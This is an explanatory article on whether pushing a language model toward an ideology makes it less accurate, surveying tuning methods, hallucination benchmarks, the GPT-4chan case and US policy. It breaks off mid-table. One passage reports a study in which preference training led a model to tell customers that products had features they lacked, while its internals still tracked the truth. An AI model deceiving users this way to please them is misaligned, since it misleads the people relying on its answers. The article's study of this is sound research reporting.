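# Does pushing a language model toward an ideology make it less accurate and more prone to hallucinate?

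## What the claim says and what it would mean for it to be true

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all run on such models. The companies that build the models have a lot of influence over how they answer political questions, and the businesses and users who adapt them have some too, though less. Critics of "woke" chatbots, of Elon Musk's Grok and of Chinese models have made much the same complaint, that a model pushed toward an ideology makes things up and gets facts wrong that it could otherwise get right.

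A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. The complaint combines several claims about hallucination, and some of them could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a rough understanding of where a model's facts come from and how pushing the model toward an ideology changes it.

### Where a model's facts come from

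Nearly all of a model's information about the world comes from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. A model holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France to the extent that its weights make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is".

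In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. After each exposure, the probability of the right completion jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. Models learn facts through repetition, partly forgetting each small gain, and may never learn a fact that rarely appears.

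Language models hallucinate even when nobody has pushed them toward an ideology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three wrong dates in three tries. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The paper derives a lower bound for such cases. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain (decline to answer, or say it doesn't know). But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses can score higher than one that abstains.

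A false answer from a left-wing or right-wing model proves very little on its own, because the claim is true only if pushing the model toward an ideology makes it hallucinate more than it otherwise would have.

### How a model gets a political line

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with an answer to imitate. If one political side wrote all the answers, the model learns that side's slant along with the format. As few as 100 examples can be enough, according to Blumenthal (2024) in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, a University of Southern California report on work by Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues.

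The training examples don't have to look partisan either. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 200 economics questions with dry, academic, factually defensible answers. Training on right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment as well, and training on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. So "ideological fine-tuning" has to cover any fine-tuning that moves a model's answers toward a political or doctrinal position, intentionally or not.

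In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. One common method first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. With either method, whoever chooses the better answers can push the model toward an ideology by preferring answers that express it.

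*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used a large model to write such pairs for a right-leaning chatbot. In one, the preferred answer describes the consequences of President Biden's policies as "devastating" and the rejected answer describes them as positive. Another pair, more troubling for accuracy, answers a question about how to make sure that sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one describes cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on that pair discourages talk of cross-checking as well as a political view. It may not make the model's facts any worse, since a model that answers from memory checks nothing in either case.

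Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) B and A together hold 65,536. The ideology is then stored in a small add-on that an operator can attach to the model or remove.

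A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's message, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The operator can use it to push an ideology by asking for one or by describing a character who has one. This seems less precise than training. When Graham and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency, its tone changed strongly but its underlying ideology shifted less coherently. Fine-tuning gave it something closer to a persona, a consistent character that its answers express across topics.

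The last method, steering, changes the model's activations while it is answering. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each word, and steering shifts them in a direction that represents an ideology. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using a dataset of 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. At each attention head (a component that carries information between words), they took the average activation for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to a standard length to get a vector v. While the model was answering, they added α·σ·v to the output of the 256 most politically responsive heads, where α sets the strength and σ adjusts for how much that head's activations normally vary.

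The model's answers on a standard political questionnaire moved left or right as intended. In some languages, though, it gave more refusals or irrelevant answers. At one setting in Turkish, the average count of these rose from 0.6 to 32.8, while in English it never went above 1.4. Such responses make the model less useful, but they need not include any false statements.

### What counts as an error

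Take a loaded question: would a $15 federal minimum wage cost jobs? In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget analysts, estimated that a bill to phase in such a wage would mean 1.4 million fewer people in work in 2025 and 0.9 million fewer in poverty. A model with a left-wing slant could go wrong, or appear to go wrong, in quite different ways. (For a right-wing one, reverse the signs.)

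| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement of fact | "No. The CBO found that the bill would not cost a single job." |
| Unsupported statement | "No. Most small employers privately admit that they could afford it." |
| One-sided selection of true facts | "The CBO estimated that the bill would bring 900,000 people out of poverty." |
| Opinion | "Nobody who works full time should be poor, so Congress ought to pass it." |
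| Refusal | "That is a political question and I can't discuss it." |

The false statement is a hallucination by any definition. The remark about small employers is harder to classify because it might be true. If the user supplied the CBO's report and asked for an answer based only on it (a grounded question), the remark is a hallucination because nothing in the report supports it. If the model was answering from stored knowledge (a closed-book question), there is no document to check the remark against, so someone would have to show that it is false before calling it a hallucination.

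Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want every study to state which "reference world" it judges answers against, and to mark a claim as unknown when that world can't settle it. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct if judged against the real world but a hallucination if judged against the passage. A study of ideological models that uses news articles and another that uses general-knowledge questions could therefore reach opposite results without either being wrong.

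A one-sided selection of facts contains no false statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, and count it separately from unverified claims. Training on such text may still harm accuracy by making a model correct falsehoods less firmly. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of supplement marketing in which every claim had research behind it and only the emphasis was slanted. The tuned model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.74 for the original.

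Complaints about bias are often about opinions and refusals, which make no factual claims to check. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that scores answers for personal opinion, lopsided coverage, unjustified refusal, and language that dismisses or inflames the user's view. The test doesn't measure whether the facts in an answer are true, so a model could do well on it and still invent statistics. OpenAI also notes that slant can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

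### Three versions of the claim

The general version of the claim is that errors rise on every subject. If so, a model trained to talk like a conservative or a socialist would also get more birthdays, boiling points and football results wrong, perhaps because the training damaged it or because the persona it acquired is careless with facts. A fair test would compare it with a control, a version of the same model trained in the same way on politically neutral material, because the training might do harm whatever its content. Graham and colleagues offer a partial check. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, their tuned models stayed within one percentage point of the original, except for one trained on plainly false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety, which dropped 16.2 points. This is some evidence that slanted but defensible material does not cause general damage.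 But GSM8K does not test factual recall, and a model that does arithmetic well can still invent quotations.

In the local version of the claim, errors rise only on subjects the ideology touches. A model pushed toward free-market views would misstate the research on minimum wages but still give the correct boiling point of mercury. This is probably closer to what most critics have in mind. It is harder to test than it seems, because the training data don't show which subjects the ideology will affect. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, for example, training on economics examples shifted the model's answers on holiday planning and food. A tester who decides which questions were "political" after seeing the results can make this version appear true or false.

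According to the emphasis-only version, pushing a model toward an ideology changes the opinions it expresses and which facts it presents, but does not increase its errors. Someone who holds this view can accept that ideological models are biased, even badly so, and still deny that they are less accurate.

In all of these cases, a model could make as many mistakes as before but make them all in one side's favour. Counting only the total would show no change, though critics could still reasonably object to the slant. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), a study of question answering from news articles, therefore treats the volume of hallucination and its ideological drift separately.

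The obvious experiment would be to tune one copy of a model to the left, another to the right and a third on neutral material, then ask all three the same factual questions. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Whether the fact is gone or only unsaid

The complaint that a model "ignores what it knows" also includes a claim about the cause of its errors. If a model gets a fact wrong after fine-tuning that it reliably got right before, the training may have overwritten the fact, or the fact may still be recoverable from the weights even though the model now says something else. The model is ignoring what it knows only in the second case.

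*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an example from outside politics. A model learned through fine-tuning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, and then began to hallucinate about real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the new "place" had a meaningless code for a name. The paper attributes the harm to interference, meaning that the model forgets more when a new fact overlaps more with those it has stored. If this carries over to politics, training a model on an ideology that includes new assertions about real politicians could make it forget what it had learned about similar people, while training that changes only its tone should do less harm.

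Liang and colleagues found the other pattern in a simulated shop, where they gave small models the product details and tested them before and after preference training for customer satisfaction. When the details showed that an item lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. Separate probing of the model's internal probabilities suggested that the training had mainly changed whether it reported the truth, rather than confusing it about what was true. Training a model to please customers is different from training it to please a political party, so extending the result to ideology is a guess, though a natural one.

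A wrong answer does not show which of the two has happened. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three open models that nobody had pushed toward an ideology. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities did, an average relative improvement of 40%. On 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of 1,000 attempts. Models therefore hold facts they do not state even without an ideological push, and a tester has to allow for that before attributing wrong answers to ideology.

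The method used to push a model helps narrow down why it makes a mistake. System prompts and steering don't change the weights, so if a mistake disappears when the operator removes the prompt, the model still had the fact. After fine-tuning, which does change the weights, the model may have lost the fact or may still have it but answer wrongly.

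## The main positions and who holds them

Three of the four main positions match the general, local and emphasis-only versions of the claim. Holders of the fourth think models already lean one way for reasons connected with accuracy, so pushing a model left would affect its accuracy differently from pushing it right.

Some invented numbers make the positions easier to tell apart, though only the pattern of errors matters. Suppose a control copy of a model gets 20 out of 100 factual questions wrong on political subjects, and 20 out of 100 wrong on other subjects such as chemistry and football. Someone then tunes two more copies equally hard, one to the left and one to the right.

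| Position | Left-tuned, political subjects | Right-tuned, political subjects | Either one, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological tuning damages accuracy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The damage stays within the subject | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Opinions move and knowledge stays | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy already leans one way | 22 | 30 (or the reverse) | No clear prediction |

Hardly anyone in the public argument is this exact, and some people hold more than one of these positions at once.

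### Ideological tuning damages accuracy

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has made this complaint since at least April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking" rival to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). He objected to OpenAI training its chatbot to be politically correct, which he called "simply another way of being untruthful" (The Daily Wire, *'I Will Create A Third Option'*). According to James Weitz's *Elon's Monster*, an article in the partisan magazine Aporia, Musk described Grok as an AI "not forced to lie for political correctness" when it came out that November.

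Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that a politically correct AI "says things that it doesn't believe" because its makers have programmed it to lie or given it "axioms that are incompatible". He said this could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it. In Musk's reading, HAL decided to satisfy both orders by bringing the astronauts there dead.

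The first mechanism in this account is lying, where the model has the right answer but gives another. The second is contradiction. In formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, and outside logic one false belief can lead to others. Musk seems to have had contradiction in mind when he warned in late 2025 that an AI could go insane "if you force it to believe things that aren't true" (Newsio, *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI*, 2025).

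Of the two explanations, contradiction is the less convincing for language models. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, points out that no language model is fully coherent in its "beliefs", because the text it learned from is inconsistent. A model trained on a great deal of both astronomy and astrology can still give the length of Mars's year. If contradictions stopped models from working, no model would work. A milder version of Musk's idea may still hold for plainly false training data, like the pseudoscience that made one of Graham and colleagues' models worse at arithmetic.

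Marcus, though a critic of Musk, expects much the same damage. In June 2025 Musk proposed using a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. Marcus took this as a plan to alter the training data. He argued that language models resemble one another because companies train them on roughly the same text, so it is hard to make one stand out, "short of using some fine-tuning tricks that likely reduce accuracy". He added that a model trained on deliberately altered data might do worse on other benchmarks. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a model gets its facts and its middle-of-the-road opinions from the same text, so a change large enough to shift the opinions also loses some of the facts. Marcus offers both remarks as expectations and cites no test for either.

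The US government adopted the complaint in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its premise is that ideological biases built into a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as the main threat to both.

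The order gives three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first example involves factual errors, since the second is a refusal and the third is an opinion.

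Musk's political opponents make the same technical claim about Grok. Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee argued in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both* (2025) that xAI can keep Grok non-woke only by limiting the knowledge it draws on or by spinning its interpretation of the data. He blamed an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority for a Grok answer that cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, while xAI blamed a programming error. ZME Science complained that Grok's owner "apparently wants it to lie", a charge Musk himself makes against ChatGPT. A VentureBeat writer who had voted for Kamala Harris urged the people who had mocked Google's Gemini over its pictures of the Founding Fathers to criticize Grok just as harshly.

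In his newsletter, Out of Control, the technology-policy writer Neil Chilson defines "Woke AI" as any generative system that someone has deliberately manipulated to favour or exclude a political or cultural viewpoint, whether left or right. His definition covers Grok, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. He objects mainly to concealment, and says he does not mind a model reflecting its developers' values if they disclose them.

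Agreement between the two sides doesn't make the position true. Each side takes its examples from the other's products, and nobody has neutrally tuned copies of those products for comparison. A strongly slanted model that made no more factual errors than its control, on political or other subjects, would refute the position. The executive order's claim that bias "can" distort answers is harder to refute, because a single distorted answer is enough to prove it.

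### The damage stays within the subject

People tend to assume this position rather than argue for it. For example, in a footnote to its guidance on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget advises that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. That makes sense if a model's politics have little effect on such summaries. An official who believed that ideology damages accuracy everywhere would want a neutral model for that job too.

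The mechanism would be that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles text similar to the training examples. Training on answers about immigration would then alter what the model writes about immigration and little else. Developers also have a commercial reason to contain the damage, since a company that wants its chatbot to avoid discussing one massacre would gain nothing and lose customers by making it worse at chemistry.

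Later training may also protect accuracy in the other subjects. Patel told Musk that most of the computing power in training goes to getting models to solve problems, and much less to "the political stuff". Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since a design either works when tested against physics or it doesn't. Continuing to reward correct solutions in physics and programming trains the model to stay accurate there, whatever it says about elections. No comparable test can detect errors in its description of a party's record.

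Musk came close to this position when discussing scientists under dictatorships. He said that most physicists, "even in the Soviet Union or in Germany", must have been very truth-seeking to make their work succeed, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about insanity, because these physicists had to repeat official falsehoods and still did good physics. He could answer that they were only pretending, whereas training might change what a model "believes". Both arguments rely on an analogy with people, and language models may not keep one subject separate from another as a frightened physicist does.

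The boundaries of a subject can also be unclear. The VentureBeat writer imagines a stockbroker using Grok to summarise market news, and Grok playing down problems at Tesla, another of Musk's companies. It is unclear whether that would count as an error on a political subject, so the tester has to list the affected and unaffected subjects before tuning the model. Finding that the slanted model makes more errors than the control on the unaffected subjects would then refute the position, as would finding no extra errors on either list.

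### Opinions move and knowledge stays

Researchers who have tuned models politically are the most likely to hold this view, since some of them have checked for wider damage and found little. Graham and colleagues, for example, tested arithmetic and found little damage.

The assumed mechanism is that a pretrained model can already write like a socialist or a libertarian, because its training data includes plenty of both, and fine-tuning makes one of these voices the default. Fine-tuning would not need to teach the model anything new or remove anything it had learned, which would explain why about a hundred examples can be enough. A socialist and a libertarian disagree about rent control but can give the same figure for last year's rents, so a model could switch voices and still give the same figure.

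Some of xAI's advertising fits this position better than the first. When the company released Grok 4.20 in February 2026, a spokesperson said that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomised" every other major model, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. The evidence for this seemingly general claim of damage was that Grok answered "No" when asked whether the United States is on stolen land, while some competitors called the matter complex. Fox News described a similar comparison that Musk shared, about whether Donald Trump is racist. The answers to both questions depend on what one means by "stolen" or "racist", so a one-word answer and a four-paragraph answer can reflect the same knowledge of history.

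The weak point of this position is its assumption that a model can adopt a partisan's voice without the partisan's factual claims. Partisans disagree about facts as well as opinions, and some of their factual claims are false. A model can't faithfully imitate a commentator who denies that the climate is warming without misstating the temperature record. The position is therefore more plausible for a model trained on factually defensible answers, like Graham and colleagues' economics answers, than for one trained on whatever a party's supporters post online.

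A badly made partisan model may also have problems unrelated to opinion. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Arya, a conservative chatbot from the social network Gab, changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when asked again, and sometimes garbled "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". The tuning could have caused these problems, or Gab may have started with a weak model. The inconsistent answers were also opinions, not false statements of fact.

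One position is that fine-tuning a model toward an ideology changes only its opinions. To test this, a researcher could take facts that the model reliably gave correctly before fine-tuning and ask for them again afterwards. If the ideological version got more of them wrong than the control did, the position would be false.

### Accuracy already leans one way

The Brookings researchers found that the mainstream chatbots still lean left when they agree to answer political quizzes, apart from Grok, which had moved right on one quiz but came out left of centre on the other. Lee argues that the lean comes from the truth. A model trained on all the credible papers about climate change, he says, will probably describe the crisis as real and urgent and suggest solutions that resemble the Green New Deal. On this view, a company has to work against what a model learned to make it right-wing, but has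 little to do to make it mildly left-wing.

Lee's argument is strongest where the evidence is settled and one party disputes it more than the other. On such a question, an accurate model will look partisan whatever its makers intended. But he doesn't separate facts from policies. Climate research can establish that the planet is warming, but that doesn't by itself establish that Congress should pass a particular programme. His list of truths also includes both the effectiveness of vaccines and the benefits of DEI for companies, although researchers still argue about the benefits of DEI.

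Weitz thinks that models lean left because their training text does, and that they repeat the left's mistakes as a result. His example is a 1947 study in which Kenneth and Mamie Clark asked black children to choose between brown and white dolls. When he asked Grok about the study, Grok's answer was that it showed the harm done by school segregation. Weitz objects that 71% of the children in integrated northern schools said the brown doll "looks bad", compared with 49% in the segregated South. He reports that Gemini and ChatGPT made the same mistake.

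This example is useful because anyone can check it against the published table. But it is a single example, chosen by a writer who favors one side, and it doesn't show whether models make more left-wing mistakes than right-wing ones. If Weitz is right about the training text in general, pushing a model to the right would remove some of its errors, at least in social science. Lee also thinks the training text links political lean to accuracy, but would expect the same push to add errors.

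The lean may also come from the training text. The Brookings researchers point to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia as large sources of it. A model could pick up the opinions of Reddit's users without becoming any more or less accurate. In that case, the link between the lean and accuracy that Lee and Weitz both assume would not exist.

Testing for a difference between left and right is hard because a model that starts left of centre has further to go to reach the right. It may therefore need more training, and more training may do more harm in any direction. Giving both versions the same amount of training will move them different distances, while training until both have moved equally far will mean training one of them more. A careful study would make both comparisons. The position would be wrong if, in each comparison, the left- and right-tuned versions made equally many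 extra errors on questions whose answers people from both parties had accepted beforehand.

### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. The executive order treats a refusal and a strange moral judgement as signs of unreliable output, and by that standard it is easy to show that ideology makes models worse. The claim that a model keeps its knowledge when pushed toward an ideology is much easier to defend if only false statements count.

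Another dispute is whether the errors come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the ideology. Musk and Marcus sound alike but would disagree on this. If a control model tuned on recipes invented as many facts as a version tuned on party manifestos, Marcus's remark about "fine-tuning tricks" would look right, and Musk would have been wrong to blame political correctness.

They also disagree about whether the model loses the knowledge or only withholds it, and Musk has said both. A model that "says things that it doesn't believe" still has the fact, and so does Lee's Grok, which "must feign ignorance". A model forced to believe a falsehood may have lost it. A different prompt might recover a withheld fact, but restoring a lost one requires new training or a document that contains it.

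The first and second positions differ on whether errors spread to other subjects. The answer determines how much most users should care, since someone who uses a chatbot for chemistry homework can ignore its views on immigration if the errors are limited to that topic.

The hardest disagreement is over who decides what is true, because counting errors requires a set of correct answers. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that federal agencies ask vendors for the results of the vendors' own bias tests. Merve Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised this guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, would give the government part of that role. Under the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a model's truthfulness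 at any time with its own benchmarks, without showing the vendor the questions or methods. A vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have to pay reasonable costs of shutting the system down. After the clause drew attention from contractors, GSA postponed it and extended the public comment period to April 3, 2026 (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

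A secret test makes it harder for a vendor to train its model to pass, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the answer key is itself slanted. The same worry applies to a test by xAI or OpenAI, or by academics whose politics the other side distrusts. Marcus told ABC News, in remarks that Good Morning America carried, that to be credible about truth, "you have to separate the truth from the politics." A tester could try to do that by asking only questions whose answers both sides accept, but such questions tend not to cover the subjects on which an ideological model is most likely to go wrong.

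## How hallucination is measured across versions of one model

The standard tests of factual accuracy consist mostly of questions whose answers both political sides would accept. Developers built them to rank rival models, though, not to measure how ideological tuning changed a single model. A researcher can use the questions for that purpose, but has to count the answers differently and train extra versions of the model for comparison.

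### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest tests consist of closed-book questions, each about a single fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which soon became an industry standard. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question was included only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

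SimpleQA has 709 questions about politics. Every question must have a single, indisputable answer, so the set can test whether a model knows when a senator took office but not whether it misstates the research on minimum wages. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, sometimes because reputable sources disagree, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian towns.

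Two other successors are leaderboards that launched in late 2025 and add new models as they appear. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite of tests, whose closed-book part has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia. Human checkers rejected or rewrote any question on which online sources disagreed, which again excludes most of what partisans argue about. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident.

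All of these tests are too hard for detecting lost knowledge. Their makers filtered out easy questions so that the best models would still have room to improve. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) all got wrong, and outside researchers can fine-tune models of this kind most easily. A model can't lose an answer it never knew, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that got 8.6% of SimpleQA right, could show a loss on only about 86 of 1,000 such questions. An older set like TriviaQA, which Haas and colleagues call saturated because modern models do so well on it, would probably work better. The hard sets are more useful for checking whether tuning makes a model guess where it used to abstain.

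Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. Someone who asks a partisan model about immigration will usually get several paragraphs, which may include invented quotations and statistics that a one-line question would never bring out.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements containing one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. For an answer y, the score is

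f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers. ChatGPT, as it was then, scored 58.3%. It did far worse on obscure people than on famous ones, and all three systems made more errors later in an answer than at the start. A tuned model that simply writes longer answers may therefore score worse, so a fair comparison has to allow for length.

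Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, using one model to extract the facts and another to check whether each was supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the method.

The formula leaves out requests the model declines, and it doesn't penalise a model for writing less. Suppose the original model makes 40 claims about a senator, 30 of them supported (75%), while the tuned version makes ten, nine of them supported (90%). The tuned version scores higher but tells the reader much less. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by counting correct and incorrect claims separately. It calls a tuned version a strict improvement only if it makes more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones.

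The method is also harder to apply to political topics. It assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions reasonably well, but an account of a disputed election would not. The method would also give full marks to a one-sided selection of true facts. A tester who thinks Wikipedia leans left won't accept it as the source for checking a conservative model. Vote counts, court records and official statistics would be less open to dispute.

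### Questions about a supplied document

The documents in Google's grounded test are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word) and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The model might have to summarise a medical study or explain what an appeals court concluded. Judge models then check whether the document supports the response.

This kind of test is useful for political topics because people who disagree about immigration can still agree on what an article about it contains. *Directional Hallucinations* uses news articles for this test and checks each sentence of the answers.

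But a grounded test can't detect lost knowledge, since a model that has forgotten a fact can still copy it from the supplied text. A model's score on grounded questions is often a poor guide to its score on closed-book ones, which test memory. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on closed-book questions and only 36.2% on grounded ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 62.1%. So a finding that political tuning leaves grounded answers unharmed is very little evidence about what the model remembers.

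### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because the answer is common in its training text. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful, perhaps because they had learned the myths more thoroughly.

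Of the tests here, TruthfulQA seems the most relevant to the worry about partisan models, because partisans repeat false beliefs and its 38 categories include politics and conspiracies. But an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both pass. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored informativeness, and one model that was truthful on 58% of questions was both truthful and informative on only 21%.

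TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. As *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains, the scorer calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Most of the early models scored below chance because they assigned high probabilities to the myths among the options.

TruthfulQA is less useful to developers now, and Haas and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated. It still matters to this subject because one model did surprisingly well on it.

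### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and white supremacist views. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, gives the number of posts as 134.5 million.

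Kilcher then used bots running the model to post on the board. They posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of all posts there. They were eventually exposed because they often posted blank messages, imitating people who had posted a picture without any words. Critics condemned this as an experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted access and then removed it, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Hundreds of AI researchers later signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done.

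Kilcher reported on the model page for *GPT-4chan* that it significantly outperformed both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. In his video, he said that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". Taken at face value, this would count against the view that ideological tuning damages accuracy, since it is hard to think of a more ideological source of training data.

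Andrey Kurenkov, a PhD student at Stanford, replied in The Gradient (2022), an online magazine he had co-founded, that GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all scored below chance on the multiple-choice task. Random guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time. A model that has absorbed a popular myth tends to choose the myth, so on questions like this it might be right only 15% of the time. If further training makes its choices more random, its score rises toward 25%, although it has learned nothing true. On the actual task, GPT-4chan scored 22.5%, and random guessing would have scored 22.6%.

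Kurenkov thought that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset had probably made the model forget some of the misconceptions. He said that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more. He didn't run that experiment, so his explanation remains a guess, but it fits the numbers well. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the same quantity of unrelated text, such as gardening posts, as a control could have easily tested it.

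GPT-4chan also did better when it wrote its own answers, which a drift toward random choices explains less directly. Kurenkov suspected that many of its answers were irrelevant to the question and so counted as truthful. He added that the automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, was probably grading text very unlike its training data. Informativeness scores would help show whether irrelevant answers raised the truthfulness score.

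Kilcher admitted that the benchmark had shortcomings, according to Mellor. He also argued that he had meant to expose them, though Kurenkov could find no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. The most useful lesson from the result is that a truthfulness score can rise after political tuning because the model was damaged, and that detecting this requires a control.

### Right, wrong and abstained

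Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 1,000 closed-book questions before and after ideological fine-tuning. The original model gets 400 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 300. The fine-tuned model gets 400 right and 500 wrong, and abstains on 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 40% | 40% |
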